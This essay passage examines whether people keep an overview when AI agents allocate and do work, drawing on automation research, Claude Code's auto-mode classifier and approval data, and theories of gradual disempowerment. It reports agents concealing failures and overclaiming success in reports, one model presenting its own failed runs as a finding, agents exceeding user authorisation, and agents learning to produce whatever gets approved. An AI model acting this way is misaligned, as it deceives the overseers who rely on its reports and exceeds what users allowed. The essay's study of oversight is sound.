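Both kinds of automation roughly doubled the share of correct answers. This is good evidence that overloaded people can know more about a situation when a machine takes over some of the work. It supports the opposing case, that a person with 2,000 claims to read would lack an overview even if AI didn't allocate the work.

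The evidence that the software should adapt to the person is weaker. The difference between the two automated versions was significant for noticing icons but not for answering questions. Adaptation also didn't help more in the more demanding missions, although the researchers had predicted it would. In those missions, every participant noticed too few icons, so the adaptive software took over for all of them at the same point as the fixed version, and adaptation can't explain any difference between the two.

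The software also marked the targets it identified on the map, and participants had to use them at the end to choose a route for a platoon. This is very different from a refund department where staff never see the agents' decisions. The findings suggest that a machine can take over work without reducing people's awareness if they still see the results and need to use them.

Parasuraman and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment without automation. When the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed for help, participants noticed only 13% of the map icons that moved at that moment, compared with 35% of those that moved while they were busy with the drone. The flash may simply have drawn their eyes away from the map. Still, an AI agent that interrupts someone for approval could also make them miss changes in whatever else they were watching.

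### Does awareness fall as automation rises?

Much of the older research used "levels of automation", scales that run from wholly manual to wholly automatic work. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris described an "out-of-the-loop" problem at the upper end of such a scale, where people who have left decisions to a machine struggle when they have to take over. Gombolay and colleagues report that in a 2004 experiment by David Kaber and Endsley, people again had better awareness at lower levels of automation. When the level changed during the work, people didn't find the more automated periods less demanding, because they were also monitoring the machine.

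Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general rule called the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As the degree of automation (DOA) rises, people and machines together perform better while the machine works properly but worse when it fails, partly because people have lost awareness. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments by the same researchers supported the rule on average.

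Eleven of the 18 experiments measured awareness. It fell with more automation in five, was unaffected in four and rose in two. The evidence was more consistent on how people coped with failures. They coped worst when automation chose what to do instead of only analysing information. A system that decides which claims a clerk will see is making such a choice, so this finding is a reason for concern about machine allocation.

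Yet Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people had a lower workload and higher awareness when the machine chose among the available options. They recovered worst from failures when the machine also carried out the chosen option. This suggests that clerks might keep a fair grasp of events if the agents made the choices but they still issued each refund themselves, though this would remove much of the benefit of having agents.

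Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the rule with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness rose with more automation. The expected effects on workload and performance during failures did not appear. The researchers conclude that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

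Wickens and colleagues object that this was not a proper test. The automated system, which guided crews through test procedures, never failed. The failure was in a plant valve, and one would expect better software to help with that. The researchers also measured awareness by asking which readings were important at a given moment, not what the readings were. An experienced operator could answer such questions from general knowledge of the plant. With eight crews in each order of testing, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on performance. The crews' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the rule.

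The first objection matters most for people overseeing AI agents, because they have to notice when the agents go wrong, and the plant experiment included no failure of that kind. But Jamieson and Skraaning's crews were trained professionals doing realistic work, while almost all the experiments in the meta-analysis used students or other novices. The rule may hold for novices and weaken with experience, and neither side's evidence can rule this out.

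In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether levels of automation predict enough to help anyone design a highly automated system. Irons and colleagues note the complaint that the levels describe how much the machine does but not how people and machines work together. That gap is serious for a question about allocation. Two refund departments could get the same automation score because each leaves 95% of claims to the agents, even if staff chose those claims in one department and the agents chose them in the other.

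### From minutes with a robot to months with agents

The Lego experiment is still the closest match to machine allocation, but a refund department differs from it in ways that could make people lose more or less awareness of their team.

The most obvious difference is scale. With only 14 jobs to assign, a participant could think about each one, and doing so probably made the plan easier to remember. Nobody can do this for 2,000 claims a day. A manager who delegates by a blanket rule, such as everything under $50, would probably remember no more about those claims than if the agents had set the rule. At that scale, taking the allocation away from the manager may reduce the manager's awareness very little, because allocating by rule gave them little to begin with.

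SAGAT scores also give equal weight to every job of every team member, which makes sense for three people in a room. It would be unreasonable to expect a manager to know what each agent was doing at 10:32, and a manager who tried to keep up would have less time to think about what mattered. In a useful version for the refund department, managers would be asked whether refusals had risen that week, which products were coming back more often than usual, and whether any agent had started to treat similar claims differently. People might score badly on single jobs and well on these questions, or the reverse. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that of seven factors, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness, so results from one kind of work may not carry over to another.

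Gombolay and colleagues point out that their participants spent one 90-minute session with the robot, while factory workers might spend years with one, and that people's preferences could change over that time. Their awareness could also change, in either direction. After six months, staff may know the agents' habits well enough to spot anything unusual by glancing at the schedule. Or they may have stopped looking at it in the second week because it was always fine. The Lego builders were questioned before either could happen.

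The robot's plans were also sound and the researchers planted no faults in them, so the error counts measure how well people remembered who did what, not whether they would have noticed a problem. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people with better awareness tend to perform somewhat better, but performance usually meant doing the task at hand. It would take an experiment in which the agents go wrong to learn whether an overseer who remembers more of the team's work would also be quicker to suspect the courier's receipts.

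## Who decides what people see when AI agents do the work?

When AI agents do the work, software decides most of what people see of it. Fixed rules used to determine which actions needed a person's approval, but in 2026 AI models began to take over that decision. Models also choose when to ask a question and what to put in the final report. People can usually look further into the work. Experienced users interrupt agents more often than beginners.

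This evidence is relevant to the first premise, that the allocator determines what people see, and to the fourth, that summaries and dashboards don't fully replace what people would have learned from the work itself. Most of it comes from software development, where people started using agents first.

### From a request to a report

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the program that misreads the courier's new receipts. An orchestrator might give one agent the faulty code and ask another to write tests. The table shows what determines what the developer sees at each step. It draws mainly on Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a setting that replaces most permission requests with automatic checks.

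| Step | What decides how much the developer sees |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator divides the job | A model |
| Agents read and search files | A fixed rule, which lets them do so without asking |
| An agent wants to run a risky command | With manual approval, a fixed rule and the developer's own settings; in auto mode, a model |
| An agent is unsure what the developer wants | A model, which chooses whether to ask |
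| A summary reaches the developer | A model, and then the developer, who can choose to look further |

The orchestrator may show the developer a plan before work starts. In auto mode, a separate classifier model then checks each task the orchestrator hands to another agent. Anthropic added this check because the receiving agent treats the orchestrator's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the developer never wanted would look fully authorised once handed over. Before the agent's results go back to the orchestrator, the classifier also reviews everything the agent did. If it finds a problem, it attaches a warning for the orchestrator, and the developer may learn of the problem only if the orchestrator passes the warning on.

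With manual approval, Claude Code asks the developer before it changes files or runs most commands. In auto mode, agents can change files inside the project without asking, because the developer can review those changes later. A classifier screens riskier actions in two stages. A quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower check determines whether to block it. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

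The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't use them to get a dangerous action classified as safe. A busy developer, by contrast, reads the agent's account of the work and little of the work itself.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. A fixed rule brings in the developer after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. This can catch an agent that keeps getting blocked on one job, but not a fault that causes two blocked actions in each of a thousand sessions. An organisation could find that fault by counting blocked actions across all its sessions, which no single developer could do from their own sessions alone. The payroll company Gusto, for example, knows that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May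 included a blocked action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Approving almost everything

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used auto mode by default, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Anthropic gives approval fatigue as one reason for the change. In October, it announced a similar change for most of its Claude apps.

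If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

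Combining the testers' refusals with auto mode's would hardly have helped, because the testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands instead of auto mode's 937. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, when the machine had low confidence, people were right often enough to raise its accuracy by ten points.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, who would probably look harder at a command that could delete their files. The decline over a session may also be partly because people who approve quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people often choose their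 own mode, perhaps based on the task, and a sample of flagged sessions can't show how often harm occurs overall.

Auto mode also looks less impressive when compared with careful human review. In 52 real cases where an agent tried to exceed what the user had authorised, its classifier missed 17%. It usually detected the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for consent. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action, and says it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

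Few people seem to work that way. Even before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, and almost half of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules to approve certain commands. These users delegate the work themselves, but they see no more of it than they would if a machine allocated it, like the manager who lets the refund agents settle every claim under $50.

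The experiment measured whether people caught one dangerous command, but not whether they could say what the agent had been doing for the past hour. Someone who approves requests without reading them closely might still get a rough idea of which parts of the program are changing, and would lose that in auto mode. But constant requests might also leave people less attention for the job as a whole. Anthropic's data can't show which effect is larger.

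People reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of these plans because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error. Still, a plan covers the whole job while changes are easy to make, and people may engage with it more for the same reason that people noticed more in one large salary table than in ten small ones. However, the agent writes the plan, and its later actions may not match it.

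### When agents ask

Agents also draw people's attention by asking questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stops to consult its user. The most common reasons were to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), request passwords or other access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%).

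On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous and considers these questions an important kind of oversight. But it warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

Relying on agents to ask questions has the same weakness as routing by confidence. An agent may ask someone whether the courier's new receipts are genuine if it is unsure, but it has no reason to ask if it is confident they are forgeries. A question can also narrow what people think about. A developer asked to choose between two ways of reading the new receipts may not consider whether other couriers have changed theirs.

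### How well do agents judge what matters?

A report on a long job leaves out most of what happened, so its usefulness depends on how well the model judges what matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, which calls for that kind of judgement. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to writing short research reports. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help. The best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results.

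*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a small experiment on other models but set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

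In terms of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, GPT-6 Astra's report was correct about the facts but wrong about what they meant. A manager who read only that report would have learned a correct figure and drawn a false conclusion from it. Checking a few of the failed runs would probably have made the manager doubt that conclusion, because those runs contained no answers. The other leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, made a different mistake when designing a graphic, including so much information that the main point was hard to see.

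Newer models also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These were a few tasks at one organisation, and a weekly report on refunds is more predictable than original research. Fable 5.1 also usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the October test and now partly automates it. Agents may therefore learn to draw a dashboard reliably before they can be trusted to decide what it should show.

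People need to take particular care with an agent's account of its own success. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement. Owen and Bye's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents wrote reports that concealed failures. Someone who relies on such a report for an overview would need another source to discover those failures.

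### Watching less and interrupting more

Experienced users may make up for approving fewer actions by watching the agent better. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when it starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

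Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that's right, people who stop approving each action could get a better overview, because they would have more attention for the job as a whole. Automation similarly helped people supervising a drone and a ground vehicle notice more on the map. Anthropic concludes that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, and it advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action.

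But interruptions can increase for other reasons. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action. People supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rate per turn can also mislead. If an agent takes twice as many actions in a turn when nobody has to approve them, a rise from 5% to 9% per turn means people interrupt slightly less often per action.

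Other figures in the study show less human involvement where agents do more. For agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because the classifying model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled, so the staff may have had less to correct. To learn whether people interrupt at the right moments, researchers would also have to find the turns in which people should have interrupted but didn't.

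*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a field study of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, identifies four components of oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of its actions, having real control over its behaviour, and intervening in time. Timely intervention depends on the other three, because when an agent begins to drift from the user's goal, the user needs enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before it alters data or deletes files. It is hard to tell from a rising interruption rate whether people have these things. Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build and deploy agents share responsibility for providing them.

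Experienced developers also take risky shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. So although people reject many plans, they may pay too little attention to what happens after they approve one. Experience helped less when developers used an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

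### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". They base this claim on earlier research and do not test it in an experiment. They apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to people who have to oversee an agent while using it for their own work. As the agent does more, these people mostly wait and approve, so they get less practice at the critical thinking they need to judge its next request.

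They also describe a feedback loop that could make the agents' reports worse. A tired overseer approves a plan quickly because it sounds convincing. The agent's developers count that approval as a success and use it in training, so the agent learns to produce whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those are harder to examine critically, so people approve even more without proper scrutiny. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether the action was right.

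In this loop, the agent learns the wrong lesson because people review its work carelessly, whereas in Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation, the AI failed to learn about videos because nobody reviewed them. If this happened in the refund department, agents might learn to write more persuasive reasons for refusing the courier's receipts without getting any better at recognising genuine ones. This would strengthen the fourth premise, since the summaries that people rely on for an overview would become less informative over time. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility. They cite evidence that people trust and prefer flattering chatbots, but none that approvals have degraded an agent in this way.

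They consider the objection that the effects on people are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt, and cite users' own reports of difficulty and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. Neither the reports nor the study is strong evidence about oversight, since people can misjudge their own decline and writing an essay is a very different task. The higher interruption rate among experienced users gives the objection some support.

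Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations, logs and tools to solve the problem. But they argue that heavy use of agents weakens the abilities people need to make sense of an explanation, and that an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. No interface can fully prevent fatigue after a long session or make an unsuitable person suitable for the job. Auto mode suggests that tools can take over some of the checking, at least for single dangerous commands, but it doesn't give developers a better picture of the whole job.

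The most ambitious objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody will need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the necessary advances, and that existing regulations require oversight now. They also expect some failures in any system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. They don't think training on people's preferences can reliably replace oversight, because people prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. This reply is convincing about present systems but doesn't rule out better alignment methods in future.

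Losing skill is related to losing the overview but separate from it, because a developer who keeps their skills may still not know what the agents changed last week. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is enough time to get out of practice. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the ability to do a task by hand from the understanding needed to oversee it. A developer can forget the exact syntax of a programming language and still oversee an agent, but has to be able to reason about how the program might fail.

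### Paying people to find almost nothing

Overseers also need a reason to look carefully, and Bastani and Cachon, in the research that Wharton describes, expect that giving them one will cost more as an AI improves. A simple calculation shows part of why. Suppose that checking one of the refund agents' decisions takes a dollar's worth of effort. Finding an error then costs $20 on average if 5% of the decisions are wrong, and $200 if 0.5% are. A lower error rate also makes it harder to tell whether a clerk is doing the job. At the higher rate, a clerk who checks 100 decisions carefully will almost certainly find at least one error, so a report of none would look suspicious. At the lower rate, a careful clerk will find none about 61% of the time, so the same report could easily come from either a careful clerk or one who approves everything without looking.

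Bastani and Cachon call the result a contracting paradox. Even when people and AI would perform best together, a rational manager might delay adopting the AI, let it work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. They suggest that oversight is cheaper when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check.

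Machine allocation offers something similar by sending people the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. A refund clerk who overturns 30% of the decisions they receive has an obvious reason to keep reading, and a manager can easily tell whether that clerk is paying attention. Allocation doesn't reduce the problem for the claims that the agents keep. Someone who looks through those claims for a pattern might work for months before finding one serious fault, and would have no findings to report until then.

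## Could this add up to a lasting loss of human control?

Letting AI allocate work could contribute to a lasting loss of human control, but the argument for this is mostly theoretical. Research on organisations explains well how people can keep the right to decide while losing most of their influence over decisions. Extending that explanation to whole societies requires several further assumptions, some of which critics dispute.

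The research on organisations is mainly relevant to the fourth premise, that summaries and dashboards don't fully replace what people would have learned from the work. The argument about societies starts from the conclusion of the four premises, that oversight weakens.

### Conclusions without their evidence

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon described what they called uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The people who receive it usually can't check it, so they have to decide how far to trust whoever sent it.

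Suppose a refund agent examines a week's receipts in the courier's new layout and concludes that they are probably forged. The orchestrator adds them to the other suspicious claims and tells the manager that attempted fraud has risen by a fifth. The manager tells the directors that the department is fighting a wave of fraud. Each message is a fair summary of the one before, but the orchestrator dropped "probably", and the directors can't tell from the manager's message that the whole increase comes from one courier's receipts.

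Every organisation does this to some extent, because its directors can't read every receipt. March and Simon pointed out that this gives influence to whoever turns the evidence into a conclusion, since that person largely determines what everyone further up accepts as fact. In the refund department, the agents now draw many of those conclusions.

One remedy is to send the uncertainty up along with the conclusion. The review *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) finds that how a system words or displays its uncertainty affects how much individuals rely on it and how accurate they are. It is unclear whether people then rely on the system sensibly or put too much faith in the uncertainty figures instead. There is even less evidence about what institutions do with such figures. In the courier example, the remedy could backfire because the agents reject the receipts with a confidence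 of 0.99, and reporting that number would make their false conclusion more convincing.

### Faults that everyone knew about

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compared the losses of two American space shuttles. *Challenger* broke apart after launch in 1986 because hot gas had eroded the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers had seen both kinds of damage on earlier flights for years and had repeatedly judged them acceptable.

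According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about both problems, but the people responsible for oversight didn't know how serious they were. She calls this structural secrecy. An organisation's structure, and its overseers' dependence on other people's information, can obscure how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals it.

NASA's four-tier Flight Readiness Review was open to all, deliberately adversarial, and meant to test every engineering judgement before a launch. But the senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their information and analysis, and each tier built on the conclusions of the tier below, so the review confirmed the original judgement. The agency's internal safety staff couldn't run their own tests. An external safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. Safety staff heard about a problem only if engineers had already classed it as serious.

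In Endsley's terms, the overseers had level 1 awareness of the damage but lacked level 2, an understanding of what it meant. More tiers of review would not have given them that understanding while every tier relied on the same source. A refund department could make the same mistake if its manager, its auditors and an outside regulator all worked from the agents' weekly summary.

The shuttles also show that access to the evidence isn't enough, because the engineers who examined the damage misjudged it too. After a flight with erosion, the next often had little or none, which convinced them they had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, they began to take it as a sign that the shuttle was working as expected. A clerk who read every claim might get used to the agents' errors in the same way.

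NASA's experience after *Challenger* suggests that such a loss can last for years, even when an organisation tries to correct it. A presidential commission told the agency to set up an independent safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office without that authority, and each space centre's safety organisation was still funded by the activities it oversaw. Seventeen years after *Challenger*, investigators found much the same organisational causes behind the loss of *Columbia*.

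### The right to decide and the power to decide

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). A person who has the right to decide but lacks the information to use it has formal authority without real authority.

In a simple version of their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose among several projects that look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them. Some would be disastrous, so picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing. The boss finds out what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her own favourite. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, as long as their interests overlap enough. If neither is informed,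 nothing happens. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability

$$(1-E)\,e$$

The projects could be new refund policies, and the agents could take the subordinate's role. Suppose the agents are informed 90% of the time. The manager is informed 60% of the time while she still reads plenty of claims, but only 20% of the time after a year of reading only what the agents send her.

| | Manager informed 60% of the time | Manager informed 20% of the time |
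|---|---|---|
| Manager decides | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Agents effectively decide | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Nobody is informed | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The agents' real authority has doubled, although the manager still signs every policy and can veto any of them.

How much the manager loses depends on the probability *α* that the agents recommend what she would have chosen herself. If a policy is worth 1 to her when it is her favourite and 0 when it isn't, her expected benefit is *E* + (1 − *E*)*eα*. As she loses touch, this falls from 0.94 to 0.88 if *α* is 0.95, and from 0.78 to 0.56 if *α* is 0.5. Losing real authority to well-aligned agents does her little harm, so the model gives no reason to object to machine allocation if people can be sure that the agents share their preferences.

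The model also suggests why managers might stop studying the policies themselves. The benefit of a small increase in *E* is proportional to 1 − *αe*, because a manager's own research only matters when her agents would otherwise have been uninformed or recommended something other than what she would choose. This is 0.75 when *α* and *e* are both 0.5, but about 0.15 when *α* is 0.95 and *e* is 0.9. The manager with better agents therefore has about a fifth as much reason to study the policies, even before counting the time it takes. The same is true of a manager who merely believes that her agents are this good, and she may have formed that belief by reading their reports.

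Aghion and Tirole also found that having a boss who knows less can be an advantage. Human subordinates put more effort into gathering information when they expect to get their way, so a boss can gain by being too busy to interfere. AI agents presumably don't need that encouragement, which removes one of the benefits that helped offset the boss's lack of information.

### Haven't managers always relied on reports?

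Managers have always depended on what other people chose to tell them. Sah (1991) observes in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that individuals can typically extract only part of the information relevant to a decision. In a refund department run entirely by people, uncertainty would also have dropped out of reports as they moved up to the manager, who would also have signed policies that somebody else had really chosen.

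An AI filter has some advantages over a human deputy, who may leave out bad news for fear of taking the blame. The manager can't rerun last month with a different deputy, but she can give a model the same claims with new instructions and compare the reports. She can also ask for every claim behind a sentence in the report. These checks are an improvement on the old department if she thinks to use them.

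The biggest change when agents settle the claims is that the evidence stays in a database no person has read. When a human deputy wrote the report, forty clerks had read the claims. If the report was wrong, some of them knew, and the manager could find out by asking one of them. With agents, nobody has read the claims and could contradict the report, even if it is better than the old one.

When one model filters information for many organisations, it can also leave the same thing out for all of them. Suppose ten shops use the same courier, and each has a human deputy with a 30% chance of leaving the strange receipts out of the weekly report. If the deputies act independently, the chance that all ten leave them out is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about six in a million. Now suppose one model writes all ten reports, has only a 10% chance of leaving the receipts out, and always makes the same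 choice for every shop. Each manager is now more likely to hear about the receipts, but the chance that none of them does has risen to 10%.

Both assumptions are extreme. Human deputies share habits and prejudices, as NASA's engineers did, and a model with different instructions in each shop would not always leave out the same things. But as more organisations share a filter, they can rely less on one of them to notice what the others missed. Whoever writes the filter's instructions could also change what all ten managers see. So some of the influence managers lose may go to a model's developer or a few executives rather than to the AI.

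### How societies stay responsive to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that people could lose influence over a whole society without a sudden AI takeover. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well only because these systems have always depended on people.

People influence societal systems such as the economy and the state explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because these systems rely on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider the implicit influence more important, and harder to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

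In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income. Firms need workers, workers earn wages, and firms compete to make what those workers want to buy. If AI does the work instead, wages shrink, strikes lose their force, and people's wishes have less effect on what the economy produces.

Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. This limited how harmful beliefs could become. That limit weakens if AI systems can create ideas and spread them among themselves.

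States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and can be less responsive to them. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies could be in a similar position.

They also argue that one system can't be relied on to correct another. For example, if people lose their wages, a government might support them by taxing AI. But those people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes, so the support that protected them economically would also weaken their political position.

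Kulveit and colleagues say that this drift can occur even if no AI system seeks power or malfunctions, and each one successfully follows its own local instructions. The forty purchasing agents, for example, each made a sound choice but together left a manufacturer dependent on one factory. Competition drives the process, because firms and states that keep people closely involved would fall behind those that don't. In the mildest outcome, people stay comfortable but lose relative influence, while in the most extreme, they lose it permanently and can't secure basic necessities.

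### Which step could machine allocation supply?

Suppose a government benefits office begins to refuse valid claims from people who have recently moved house. Before the office corrects this, someone has to notice the pattern, someone has to object, and the office needs a reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues mostly worry about the reason to listen, since a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes or labour can ignore them. Letting AI allocate claims could also make officials less likely to notice the pattern, because they would see only the claims routed to them.

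*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires goals that don't conflict, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing can fail because information is distorted, too coarse or too late. Loss of overview is a failure of sensing, and it can undermine control even if people still have the power to intervene. The paper also notes that people can lose control without an AI gaining it.

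Kulveit and colleagues come close to discussing machine allocation in their section on states. They expect bureaucracies to become harder for people to oversee, and suggest that any human review may itself depend on more AI. In their extreme scenario, people could disappear from government through "systems that route around human input as a source of error or delay". But they don't claim that people will lose track of the other cases when a system sends them only some. This is an inference from the research on automation and delegation. The routing they describe also excludes people, whereas a system that learns to defer sends people cases when their input is predicted to improve the result.

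Replacing workers with agents erodes people's implicit control, and letting machines allocate work could also erode the explicit control of those who still have some. If agents take over the work of thirty-four of the forty refund clerks, a strike by the other six will achieve little, whoever chooses which claims they read. Those six still have the authority to overrule the agents, but if a machine chooses their claims, they may no longer know when to use it.

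That could make disempowerment harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. A company where a manager approves every policy might report that fraction as zero. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company would be counting formal authority, so the agents' real authority could rise from 0.36 to 0.72 without changing the reported fraction.

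### Attention as a mechanism

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) connects allocation to disempowerment more directly. Sahoo imagines governments around 2049, after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, that use AI systems to direct attention and money. These systems favour the most vivid and urgent issues over slow problems that may matter more. Sahoo calls the resulting neglect policy myopia.

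In Sahoo's account, human deliberation begins to look inefficient beside an algorithm that can respond to a crisis at once, so institutions bypass it. Each time they do, they lose some of the expertise and standing that people need to challenge the system's decisions, which makes the next bypass look more sensible. An economist who forecasts long-term risks, for example, will leave an institution that keeps interrupting that work for emergencies. Once human capacity falls below a certain level, rebuilding it would compete with crisis response for money, and the institution never makes the investment. The AI systems then continue to act on the values people gave them decades earlier, even if people's values have changed.

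Sahoo turned these mechanisms into equations and simulated them. Human capacity fell to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with formal ways to contest the systems' decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems. Sahoo concludes that such measures only delay the outcome. These timelines reflect the model's assumptions and shouldn't be read as forecasts, because nobody can observe governments that don't yet exist. The model also treats each institution's neglect of its own capacity as rational. The outcome is less certain if some institutions value that capacity enough to preserve it, as Sahoo's proposals require. Those proposals include protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate over some major decisions even when it is inefficient.

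The refund router selects claims for clerks by how doubtful they are, not how salient, so it can send them a dull claim and hold back a dramatic one. Both rules still leave out inconspicuous problems in cases where the system's confidence is high. Learning to defer, which applies a fixed penalty for using a person's time, is a small existing example of software designed to use human attention sparingly. Staff time is expensive, though, so a system that ignored that expense would be badly designed.

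### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the risk worse. Both treat people as onlookers, he says, when in reality people interpret what is happening, organise, and change the course of events.

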